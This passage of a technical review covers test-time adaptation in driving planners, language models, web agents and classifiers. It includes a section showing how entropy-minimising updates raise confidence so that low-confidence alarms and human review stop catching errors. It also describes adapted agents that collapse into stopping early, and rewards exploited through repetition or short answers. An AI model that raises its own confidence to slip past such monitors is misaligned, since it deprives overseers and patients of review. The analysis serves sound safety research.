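Sima and colleagues also built a harder set, navsafe, from 229 of the same moments. Centaur beat Hydra-MDP in nine of navsafe's ten kinds of situation, in some by more than 40 points, but scored 59.3 to Hydra-MDP's 71.6 when the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians. They had searched for these moments by ranking recordings by Hydra-MDP's score. This makes the comparison partly unfair, since almost any change to a planner looks good on cases chosen because the original did badly on them.

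None of these tests lets the car's actions change later frames. At each test moment, the planner receives four frames covering 1.5 seconds of recorded driving and plans the next four seconds. NAVSIM, the software behind navtest, then computes where that plan would take the car while all other traffic follows its recorded path. The next test moment comes from the recording, regardless of what the planner chose. Sima and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name closed-loop testing as future work.

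The results are therefore good evidence that one update improves a single four-second plan, starting from a position a human driver had reached. They don't show that Centaur makes a whole drive safer. The four frames used for each update also came from human driving. If Centaur were driving and drifted towards the kerb, all four frames would show the drift, and averaging their gradients wouldn't remove it. Greater decisiveness could stop a car from wavering between two paths or commit it to a wrong one, and a test that ends after one plan can't show which happens more often.

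### Open-loop scores and whole drives

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tested planners with good open-loop scores by having them control a simulated car. Their driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average quality of the driving. In eight-second drives with recorded traffic, the human expert scored 91.1, while RAP, a planner they cite as an example of near-human open-loop performance, scored 52.1.

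Better open-loop scores didn't guarantee better driving. After further training on an open-loop reward, DiffusionDriveV2 scored higher than its predecessor, DiffusionDrive, on NAVSIM but lower in closed loop (29.8 against 43.3). The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell quickly once drives lasted longer than the four seconds covered by a plan.

Zhao and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. The first is observational shift, where the simulator's images look different from those in training. To isolate it, they kept the car on the recorded route and changed only the images, which made the plans much worse. They then trained a separate network to translate the planner's features from one image style to the other, using pairs of images that showed the same scene in both styles. This recovered much of the lost accuracy.

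Zhao and colleagues consider the second part, objective mismatch, the main cause, and it remained after they had corrected the images. The planners learned to judge complete four-second paths against recorded driving. In closed loop, the car follows only the first half-second of a plan before making another, and the other cars may respond. The researchers let planners choose between the same candidate paths using either their own scores or the true quality measure. The difference in driving score between these two methods widened as drives became longer than one plan, so the planners often proposed better paths than the ones they chose.

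Their remedy does not change the planner's parameters. A separate scorer rates each candidate path on collisions, road boundaries, traffic lights and comfort over the next four seconds, and picks the best. The car also keeps its previous plan unless a new one scores higher, which reduces abrupt changes of plan. The table gives driving scores before and after they added the image correction and the scorer.

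| Planner | Recorded traffic | Traffic that reacts | Aggressive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 → 67.8 | 45.3 → 62.7 | 38.7 → 55.0 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 → 61.5 | 31.9 → 54.0 | 28.2 → 47.6 |
| RAP | 52.1 → 80.9 | 60.0 → 79.1 | 51.8 → 65.9 |

These large gains are weak evidence for updating a model while it drives. Zhao and colleagues call the whole system test-time adaptation, although they train the image correction in advance and the scorer involves no training at all. The scorer also uses the same terms as the final driving score, so it optimises almost exactly what the test measures. It assumes an accurate map and good estimates of how other vehicles are moving, which gives it information that Centaur's entropy loss lacks. One comfort measure still got much worse with recorded traffic, falling from 92.8 to 46.2 for RAP.

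Adapting the perception side can recover much of the performance lost to unfamiliar images, but it doesn't correct a planner's poor choice between paths. Centaur updates the layers that make that choice, but its loss rewards agreement among the planner's existing scores. If those scores are systematically wrong about closed-loop driving, greater agreement won't correct them. Zhao and colleagues didn't test Centaur, so its closed-loop effect remains unknown.

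### Learning the consequences in advance

Lin and colleagues addressed the same mismatch by exposing the system to the consequences of different actions before deployment. In the reconstructed streets described earlier, a simulated car follows altered versions of a trained planner's plans, which are turned by up to 10 degrees, shortened or given added noise. The method records what the cameras would have seen and how well each drive went. It discards drives that stray too far from the recorded route, because the rendered images become unreliable there.

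Two new networks learn from this material, while the original planner stays frozen. One generates several corrected versions of the planner's path. The other estimates the long-term value of each version from four components: following the route, staying near the centre of the lane, avoiding collisions and keeping to a suitable speed. During a drive, the car takes the path with the highest estimated value.

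In closed-loop tests on 70 street scenes, this raised UniAD's overall score from 19.4 to 66.4. Two other planners also improved, VAD from 31.9 to 67.0 and LTF from 46.7 to 60.0. Much of the improvement came from finishing the route, and UniAD's completion rate rose from 39.4% to 93.6%. Collision avoidance improved less, from 56.9 to 76.4 for UniAD, and hardly changed for LTF.

The extra data alone weren't enough. A similar planner trained on the same simulated drives, but without the value estimates, scored 45.1. The 70 scenes were in the training set, so these figures come from favourable conditions, though Lin and colleagues also report improvements in new scenes and in dangerous situations.

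Like TEMPO's critic, the value network estimates what happens after an action, and it learned this partly from the planner's mistakes. The whole system stays fixed during deployment, so the network can't learn about conditions missing from the simulated drives, such as an icy road. Centaur is the only one of these three driving methods that updates a planner on the road, but unlike the other two, it hasn't been tested in closed loop.

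## Adapting language models and software agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The next prediction depends on that token, so generation is itself a closed loop, even when the model's parameters never change. If the model makes an arithmetic error in the third line of a solution, the fourth line starts from the wrong number.

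This loop usually ends with the answer, because the model's answer to one question doesn't affect the next question. A software agent is also in a larger loop, since its text includes actions, such as clicking a button, that change the page it sees next.

### Training on text the model did not write

The usual training loss for a language model carries over to deployment unchanged. For each position t in a prompt, it is

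L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

A prompt contains the correct next token for every position except the last, so a 1,000-token prompt supplies 999 training examples. The next-token loss is still a surrogate, because predicting the next word of a contract isn't the same as answering a question about it.

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, trained on text from outside the prompt. For each input, their system retrieved similar passages from a large index and trained the model on as few as 20 of them, taking one gradient step on each. Predictions improved on more than 20 kinds of text, and a small GPT-2 came much closer to the performance of a model over ten times its size. The method reuses the original training loss and settings, as *Reproducibility Report* (2025) points out, so there is little to tune, but it requires a large, good index.

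Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, adapt to the prompt alone. Gradient steps through the whole network would be expensive, so they change one weight matrix W in each of several layers. The change ΔW minimises

‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X holds the values that enter this part of the layer at each position in the prompt. Y holds targets computed from the layer's state one position later, after the network has read the next token. The second term keeps the change to the weights small. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient steps. The model answers with the changed weights, and the method then restores the original weights.

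On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, accuracy rose by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B. The model needs further training beforehand, so this is test-time training rather than fully test-time adaptation. Feedback is hardly a concern here, since people wrote the training text and each update lasts for only one answer.

### Entropy and majority votes

The other losses use text that the model wrote itself. For a response y to a prompt x, the average entropy of the next-token distribution is

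(1/|y|) Σₜ H(p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of training language models to lower the entropy of their own predictions. The first sampled responses and used ordinary fine-tuning to lower the entropy at each token position. The second used reinforcement learning, which samples several responses, scores each with a reward (here, negative entropy) and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

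Fine-tuning treats the sampled text as fixed, so it follows the loss term of the closed-loop gradient. Reinforcement learning changes which text the model writes, so it follows the data term. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore get more reward by writing text that is easy to continue, much as the warehouse robot could lower its average entropy by facing a wall.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote as the reward. For each test question:

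1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model on 32 of the 64.

After Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the test questions without their solutions, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

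On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 5 three times, 12 once, and six different wrong numbers. The majority answer is 5, so the six scattered answers correctly get 0, and six of the ten rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the three 5s. High reward accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an update helps on the question it came from.

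### Sharpening what the model already favours

In 2025 several groups reported large gains from training models only to be more confident. Agarwal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on negative entropy matched or beat strong reinforcement learning methods that used 60,000 labelled examples. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from one unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps. The researchers trained their own model from scratch on data that excluded the test material, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

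Ten training steps on one example can't teach a model much mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues also improved results by adjusting the next-token probabilities during generation, without changing any parameters, which suggests that the models already had much of the ability.

Some of the early gain comes from how the model presents its answers. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gain to better instruction following and only a little to better reasoning. TTRL's results fit this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and 22.3% of the hardest. A model held back mainly by its mathematics would have shown a much wider gap. After training, it solved 71.2% and 39.2%, and its answers to the easiest problems had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original answers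 may have been cut off.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rest as sharpening, meaning that training amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to one round of majority-vote rewards is

p ← p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

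With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72, whether or not that answer is correct, so its probability p rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93 over three rounds. Real training makes only part of this change in each round.

He and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it initially preferred. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

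Sharpening each question separately can't fully explain TTRL's gains. It could never lift accuracy above that of the model's original majority vote, and TTRL exceeded that vote by more than 20 points in one experiment. What the model learns on one question evidently carries over to others. He and colleagues also saw this. Training on each of six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

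### Limits found since

In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below the starting model's. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, also became rarer. These words tend to appear where the next token is uncertain, so a loss that penalises uncertainty discourages them.

He et al. tuned five such rewards and found that nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

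Results conflict for models that companies have already trained to follow instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found little gain and often a loss, whereas *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements across families of such models.

The number of questions also matters. With 600 steps in every case, He and colleagues' training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but failed consistently on 512 or more. Training on a test set of 40 problems was stable as well, and they consider small test sets a safe use of the method. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference with a model of N yes-or-no questions. The log-odds zᵢ of "yes" for question i depend on a parameter for that question alone and on one that all the questions share. On average, training changes zᵢ in proportion to

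(1/N) F(zᵢ) + λ² × (average of F over all questions)

F is the push from the majority vote towards the currently preferred answer, and λ is the strength of the shared parameter. With λ = 0.1, the two terms have equal weight at N = 100, but at N = 1,000 the shared term has ten times the weight of the other. As the number of questions grows, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. Above a critical N, every question ends with the same answer. This is the same shared shift as in the dogs-and-cats example, but caused by a majority vote instead of entropy minimisation.

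Ding tested the idea on a small transformer that compares sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it made the network collapse again. A bonus for balanced answers, similar to SHOT's diversity term, stopped the network from giving a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. Forecasts made from the network before training were right about collapse in only 71% of cases, so an operator couldn't rely on them to choose a safe number of questions.

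Taking more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a vote of three picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a vote of 64 about 95%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from the chance variation between samples. They can reduce the effects of chance, but conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside information. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows how much wrong pseudo-labels matter, because training stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to mask them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside information by checking the popular answer with a tool.

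### Entropy minimisation in an agent that uses a screen

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies entropy minimisation to an agent that operates websites. At each step the agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives a screenshot, writes a short thought and chooses one action, such as clicking, typing or declaring the task finished. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, has at most 30 steps.

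The tasks came from two benchmarks of simulated websites. The WebArena stream had 108 tasks on a shop, its administration pages, a code-hosting site and a forum. The VisualWebArena stream had 137 tasks on a shop, a classified advertisements site and a forum. The agent went through each stream three times, in a fixed order, and the researchers restored the websites between rounds.

Adaptation changed only a small add-on to the network, about 0.2% of its size. The loss was the average next-token entropy over the agent's own responses in a sliding window of four recent episodes. The window included episodes whether or not they succeeded.

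| Stream and version | Wins in each round | Total wins | Episodes that ended at step one, by round | Entropy, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, frozen (average) | 22, 18, 21 | 61 of 411 | 36, 35, 33 | – |
| VisualWebArena, run 1 | 18, 4, 1 | 23 | 55, 90, 117 | 0.116 → 0.014 |
| VisualWebArena, run 2 | 22, 10, 4 | 36 | 48, 53, 83 | 0.113 → 0.012 |
| VisualWebArena, run 3 | 20, 6, 8 | 34 | 48, 87, 76 | 0.114 → 0.014 |
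| WebArena, frozen (average) | 20, 22, 23 | 65 of 324 | 5, 6, 6 | – |
| WebArena, run 1 | 21, 24, 21 | 66 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.111 → 0.016 |
| WebArena, run 2 | 22, 19, 17 | 58 | 3, 3, 5 | 0.107 → 0.015 |
| WebArena, run 3 | 24, 24, 22 | 70 | 6, 8, 18 | 0.113 → 0.014 |

On VisualWebArena the agent largely stopped acting. By the third round, it ended between 76 and 117 of the 137 episodes at the first step, either by giving an answer or by claiming to have finished. On WebArena it kept working and completed tasks about as often as the frozen agent. Entropy fell about seven- to ninefold in all six runs, so an operator who watched only the loss would have seen apparent success on both streams.

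### How an agent learns to stop

A toy agent with only two actions continues with probability 0.45 and stops with probability 0.55. Using the entropy gradient given earlier, a step of size 1 lowers the probability of continuing to about 0.438. It falls to 0.18 after ten steps and 0.04 after 20. If only continuing can complete the task, success falls from 45% to 4% while the loss improves at every step. The loss doesn't include the consequences of stopping, so the updates are the same whether an early stop wastes a second or leaves an invoice unpaid. An agent that started with a 0.55 probability of continuing would end up always continuing, even when it should stop.

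Entropy minimisation can make an agent more likely to stop even when it usually continues, because the probability of continuing is divided among many possible clicks. The frozen agent ended only about 26% of its VisualWebArena episodes at the first step, so if stopping and continuing had been its only two options, entropy minimisation would have favoured continuing. But suppose it stops with probability 0.26 and splits the rest equally among ten clicks, at 0.074 each. Stopping is then the most probable single action, and one entropy-minimisation step of size 1 raises its probability to 0.31. On WebArena, the frozen agent ended about 5% of episodes at the first step. With stopping at 0.05 and ten clicks at 0.095 each, the same step lowers the probability of stopping slightly, to 0.048.

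This probably partly explains why the two streams differ, although the actual loss covers every token of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the shares of episodes aren't the probabilities of a single decision. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude only that sharpening the agent's existing preferences either makes it collapse or leaves it where it was. The prompt includes an instruction to finish immediately if the goal is already met, which makes stopping a natural choice, but both streams used the same prompt, so it doesn't explain the difference.

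Feedback may have made the collapse worse, because the agent's actions determine its next training data. As the agent stops early more often, more of the four episodes in its window consist of a single response that ends the task, leaving fewer examples of other behaviour. Wang, Gu and colleagues' own method weights every episode in the window equally. If the entropy version does too, an immediate stop counts as much as a 20-step attempt.

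The experiment doesn't measure how much this contributes. This could be tested by adapting a second copy of the agent on episodes recorded from a frozen copy, as Luo and colleagues did with generated text. If the second copy also learned to stop, sharpening alone would be enough to explain the behaviour.

Three runs are enough to establish the collapse in this setting. The frozen agent solved 64, 59 and 60 tasks in its three VisualWebArena runs, while the adapted agent solved 36 in its best run. That gap is far larger than the variation between runs, and in every run the adapted agent ended tasks at the first step much more often than the frozen agent did. But all the runs used the same agent, learning rate and task order, so they don't show how often other agents would collapse, or whether the filters and anchors developed for image classifiers would have prevented it.

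The WebArena result is less certain. The adapted agent had 66, 58 and 70 wins, against 63, 64 and 68 for the frozen agent, and totals that vary this much could hide a gain or loss of a few wins. In the third run, the number of episodes that ended at the first step rose from 6 to 18 over the three rounds. That could be chance or the start of the same collapse, and it would take a longer stream to tell which.

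### One attempt per task

Wang, Gu and colleagues define fully test-time adaptation for such agents by three constraints. The agent gets no correct answers or human feedback, it learns only during deployment, and it has one attempt at each task. Tent has no counterpart to the third constraint, which reflects the fact that an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. The agent also can't use TTRL's vote, because in a shopping task it would have to place 64 orders to find the most common purchase.

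Their method, SOLO, replaces confidence with a judgement of the whole episode:

1. A separate model, the judge, reads the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, and decides whether the agent completed the task.
2. If it decides that the agent failed, another model looks for a smaller task that the first part of the episode did complete. An agent that failed to buy the cheapest kettle may still have found the kettles and sorted them by price.
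3. A third check compares this smaller task with the actions and the resulting screen.
4. Successful episodes and accepted parts enter a window of four. Each new entry triggers one gradient step, provided that the window contains at least one judged success.

By default, all three roles use OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. None of them provides the correct action. At each position, the training target is the agent's probabilities for its four most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to one. If these probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the targets are about 0.63, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.05. The update shifts probability from less likely tokens to these four while preserving their proportions, whereas an entropy step raises the first token's probability relative to the second's.

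The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The judge's precision is the share of its accepted episodes that the benchmark also counted as successes.

| Stream | Agent | Frozen | SOLO | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | UI-TARS-7B | 20.8% | 25.8% | 0.60 |
| WebArena | Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.1% | 24.9% | 0.66 |
| VisualWebArena | UI-TARS-7B | 16.7% | 20.0% | 0.61 |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.8% | 20.9% | 0.51 |
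| MobileWorld (phone apps) | UI-TARS-7B | 6.1% | 9.2% | 0.44 |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.7% | 13.3% | 0.63 |

The gains of three to six points are consistent, but even in the best case the agent fails about 74% of its tasks. On MobileWorld, a three-point gain amounts to about four more successes in 120 episodes. On the same benchmark, a method that stores past experience in the prompt without changing the weights matched SOLO for one of the two agents.

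A third to a half of the web episodes that the judge accepted were failures, but the judge's accuracy mattered surprisingly little. When Wang, Gu and colleagues replaced the judge with the benchmark's own scoring, which is correct by definition, SOLO did no better, succeeding on 20.5% of tasks on VisualWebArena and 23.4% on WebArena. With Qwen3-VL-8B in all three supporting roles, the success rates were 17.3% and 24.2%, still above those of the frozen agent. The researchers suggest that the judge works as a rough filter, and that episodes that look like completed tasks are useful even when some detail is wrong.

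This filter also blocks the route to collapse described above. SOLO skips any failed episode that ended at its first step, so an immediate stop becomes training data only if the judge accepts it as a success. But SOLO differs from entropy minimisation in its loss as well as its choice of episodes. Wang, Gu and colleagues didn't try the entropy loss on judged episodes, or SOLO's loss on all episodes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the judge.

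SOLO's agents also drifted. On WebArena, Qwen3-VL-8B's average episode grew from 9.4 steps in the first round to 11.9 in the third, and the share of episodes that used all 30 steps rose from 7% to 19%. The frozen agent stayed at 9 to 10 steps. On VisualWebArena, that share rose from 4% to 15%. UI-TARS-7B's episodes became slightly shorter.

A harsher version of the loss, which trained the agent to reproduce the exact tokens it had used, made the agent run too long instead of stopping early. By the third round, 74% of its WebArena episodes ran until the limit, and its success rate was back at about the frozen agent's level.

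Three rounds are too few to tell whether SOLO's own drift would level off or continue. Setting the add-on to zero restores the frozen agent exactly, but it doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made to accounts. Wang, Gu and colleagues didn't test any way to detect when a reset is needed, and in their setting the operator has no correct answers to check against.

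## Effects on safety monitoring and security

In many deployed systems, a person checks the answer or a cautious fallback takes over when the model's confidence is low. A hospital might send a doctor every scan that its classifier labels with less than 90% confidence, and a car might alert its driver when the planner's entropy is high. These safeguards work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

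Entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a tumour "normal" with a probability of 82%, and a monitor sends the scan to a doctor because that is below its confidence threshold. Four gradient steps of size 1 on the entropy of that prediction would raise the probability to 91%, above the threshold, and the doctor would no longer see the scan. The loss and the monitor both depend on the classifier's confidence, so an update that lowers the loss also makes the monitor less likely to flag the prediction. Rotation and reconstruction losses don't act on confidence directly, but they can change it through the shared features.

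### Calibration and false alarms

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total. If 60 of 100 predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 40 have 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

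Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful low-confidence alarm. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers. An overconfident model may still be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, in which case a higher threshold would make the alarm useful again.

The false positive rate of an alarm meant to catch errors is the share of correct answers that set it off. Researchers often report this rate at the threshold where the alarm catches 95% of errors. At that threshold, the rate would be zero for a perfect alarm and 95% for one that went off at random.

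In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Tent to adapt a classifier to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The classifier's calibration error rose steadily and had tripled by the end, although the corruption never changed. Tent also recomputes the normalisation statistics, but doing so had made probabilities more reliable in Nado and colleagues' tests, so the entropy loss is the likelier cause.

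Adaptation can worsen calibration even when the model's answer stays the same. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) studies models that match images to text. It isolates the images whose answer doesn't change and examines how adaptation sharpens those predictions. It analyses the loss of calibration through the change in entropy relative to the frozen model.

### COME and later remedies

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) tracked the alarm's performance while Tent adapted a vision transformer to ImageNet-C images with heavy snow. The model's uncertainty fell quickly. The false positive rate dipped very briefly and then climbed, while accuracy rose briefly before the model collapsed. Updating only on the images with the lowest entropy didn't prevent this. Snow and frost were the only two of the 15 corruptions on which Tent ended up less accurate than the frozen model, although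 the paper presents snow as typical.

Averaged over all 15, the false positive rate was 67.5% for the frozen model and 70.1% with Tent, while accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.8%. This small difference understates the problem for an operator, because each rate uses a threshold chosen for that model using the correct labels, which an operator doesn't have. If the operator keeps the frozen model's threshold, the alarm catches fewer errors as confidence rises.

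COME lets the model lower its loss without choosing a category. From the score f_k for each of K categories, it computes a share of belief b_k and a share u for "I do not know":

b_k = (exp(f_k) − 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ exp(f_k)

COME divides a total of one into shares for each class and for "I do not know", and minimises the entropy of these shares. If one photograph has scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and another has scores of 1 and 0, Tent treats them alike because "dog" has a probability of 73% in both. In COME, the first photograph has shares of 0.63 for "dog", 0.17 for "cat" and 0.20 for "I do not know". The second has shares of 0.46, 0 and 0.54. Because "I do not know" has the largest share in the second photograph, lowering the entropy can increase that share.

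A trained model usually puts far more belief in one category than in u, so this option has little effect alone. COME therefore also stops the loss from increasing the overall size of the scores, which keeps u close to the frozen model's value. Zhang, Bian and colleagues prove that this limits the model's confidence in each picture. But with 1,000 categories the limit is so close to 100% that it has no practical effect, so the case for COME depends on the experiments.

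Adding COME to Tent raised average accuracy to 61.2% and lowered the false positive rate to 66.5%. The gain was largest where Tent collapsed. In a separate comparison of COME's parts, COME reduced Tent's false positive rate on the worst corruption from 95.3%, no better than a random alarm, to 71.4%. The "I do not know" option alone changed the average false positive rate by only 0.2 points, while the limit on the scores lowered it by 2.2 points.

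COME protects well against collapse, but it doesn't distinguish errors well from correct answers. To catch 95% of the errors, a reviewer would have to check about two thirds of the correct answers. In their survey, Niu and colleagues list COME among several safeguards against collapse and note that these safeguards require additional calibration.

Standard calibration methods assume a model that has stopped changing. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the scores by a constant tuned on labelled data, and later updates can make that constant wrong. Nam and colleagues instead compute a new confidence for each image in three steps, without changing the model's answers:

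1. Make 20 versions of the image with a different style, by altering the mean and spread of the values in the network's first layer.
2. Find the share of these versions that get the same answer as the original.
3. Multiply it by one minus the share of versions with distorted content that still get that answer.

The third step protects against collapse. A model that labels everything "geyser" passes the style test perfectly, but it gives the same answer when the content is distorted, so its confidence falls to zero.

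With Tent on a ResNet-50, this method had a calibration error of 6.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 22.7% for temperature scaling. On ImageNet-C, the errors were 10.0% and 23.9%. The method had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings, but it needs extra forward passes for each image. These results don't measure how many mistakes an alarm based on the recalibrated confidence would catch.

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss instead. It finds that adapting the text prompt of an image-and-text model by entropy minimisation makes the model overconfident. Its loss trains the prediction for the original image to match a target built from altered copies, and accounts for the target's uncertainty. This improved both accuracy and calibration.

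### When the alarm is also the loss

Sima and colleagues propose Centaur, which minimises the entropy of a driving planner's five directions. They suggest that this entropy could also be used to warn a human driver to take over.

In the test of the warning, a plan counted as a failure if its driving score was zero, which happened at 15.6% of the test moments with the original planner, Hydra-MDP. An alarm set at an entropy of 0.8, half the maximum, caught 62.8% of these failures and classified 73.6% of all moments correctly. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 24%. Over the 12,146 moments, the alarm would catch about 1,190 failures, miss about 700 and go off about 2,500 times when the plan had not failed.

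Sima and colleagues report these detection rates only for planners that had not been updated. Centaur lowers the entropy before it makes the plan, so the same threshold may miss more failures. They also tried a version that updates only when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which means that high uncertainty that could have warned the driver triggers an update that reduces it.

A direct test would run both planners on the same moments and record Centaur's entropy after each update, along with whether its new plan failed. The researchers could then compare the share of failures caught in two ways:

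- at the old threshold of 0.8
- at thresholds that give both planners a false positive rate of 24%

If Centaur did worse only at the old threshold, its entropy would still separate good plans from bad ones, and developers could choose a new threshold. If it also did worse at equal false positive rates, the updates would have removed information about failures that no threshold could recover.

The test should also count undetected failures, because a planner can fail less often and still become more dangerous to rely on. Suppose updating reduced failures from 15.6% to 10% of moments, but the alarm then detected only 30% of failures. Undetected failures would rise from 5.8% to 7% of moments.

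The alarm could use the entropy of a frozen copy of the planner, which updates wouldn't lower. But that entropy measures the frozen copy's uncertainty about its own plan, and the updated planner may fail at other times.

### Inputs from unknown classes

A classifier trained on ten categories normally has to choose one of them, even for a picture that belongs to none, so low confidence is the main sign that something is wrong. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) measured how adaptation affects this sign.

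In the first test, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10-C and half from corrupted photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10-C's categories. The detection score in the table is the chance that a random picture from a known category gets higher confidence than a random unknown one, so random guessing would score 50%. The last column uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the known pictures.

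| Method | Accuracy on known categories | Detection score | Unknown pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| Tent, separate outputs | 85.1% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 88.8% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 61.3% |

Li and Shelhamer also call the last column a false positive rate, but their "positive" is a picture accepted as known. A false positive is therefore a missed alarm in their paper and a false alarm in *COME*.

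Tent improved the classifier's accuracy but worsened the detection of unknown inputs. SoTTA, which adapts only on confident predictions, had the highest accuracy and the poorest detection. UniEnt lowers entropy on inputs it judges to be known and raises it on those it judges unknown, which gave the best detection of the methods compared. The version of Tent with separate outputs gives each category its own probability, so all the probabilities can be low at once. It avoids most of the conflict between accuracy and detection and loses only 0.2 points of accuracy, but the developer must first retrain the final layer on source data.

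Tent's effect on detection also depends on the kind of unknown picture. When the unknown pictures came from CIFAR-100-C, whose objects look more like those in CIFAR-10-C, Tent's detection score was 77.0%, almost the same as the frozen model's 77.6%.

Li and Shelhamer then varied the share of unknown pictures in each batch, mixing ImageNet-C with corrupted pictures of related objects outside its 1,000 categories. They never reset the model. OSTTA, another method in the table, ignores an input if the model's confidence on it falls after an update.

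| Method and network | Accuracy with 25%, 50%, 75% unknown | Detection score with 25%, 50%, 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ResNet-50 | 18.2%, 18.2%, 18.2% | 43.5%, 43.5%, 43.5% |
| Tent, ResNet-50 | 7.2%, 5.6%, 4.0% | 45.2%, 42.7%, 39.2% |
| OSTTA, ResNet-50 | 40.1%, 38.3%, 35.0% | 43.8%, 43.0%, 41.9% |
| UniEnt, ResNet-50 | 36.7%, 35.5%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 50.1%, 53.6% |
| SAR, ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 29.6%, 26.3%, 18.4% | 41.4%, 41.0%, 43.8% |
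| SAR, vision transformer | 54.4%, 53.7%, 55.6% | 69.3%, 68.5%, 71.0% |

Accuracy fell for every adapting ResNet-50 as the share of unknown pictures rose. Tent's accuracy was already only 9.6% without any unknown pictures, so adding them worsened a collapse that would have happened anyway. Li and Shelhamer write that all the detection measures got worse too, but the measures for UniEnt improved. The frozen ResNet-50 already detected unknown pictures worse than guessing, so adaptation could not make detection much worse. The vision transformer was much better at detection, and the share of unknown pictures had little effect on it.

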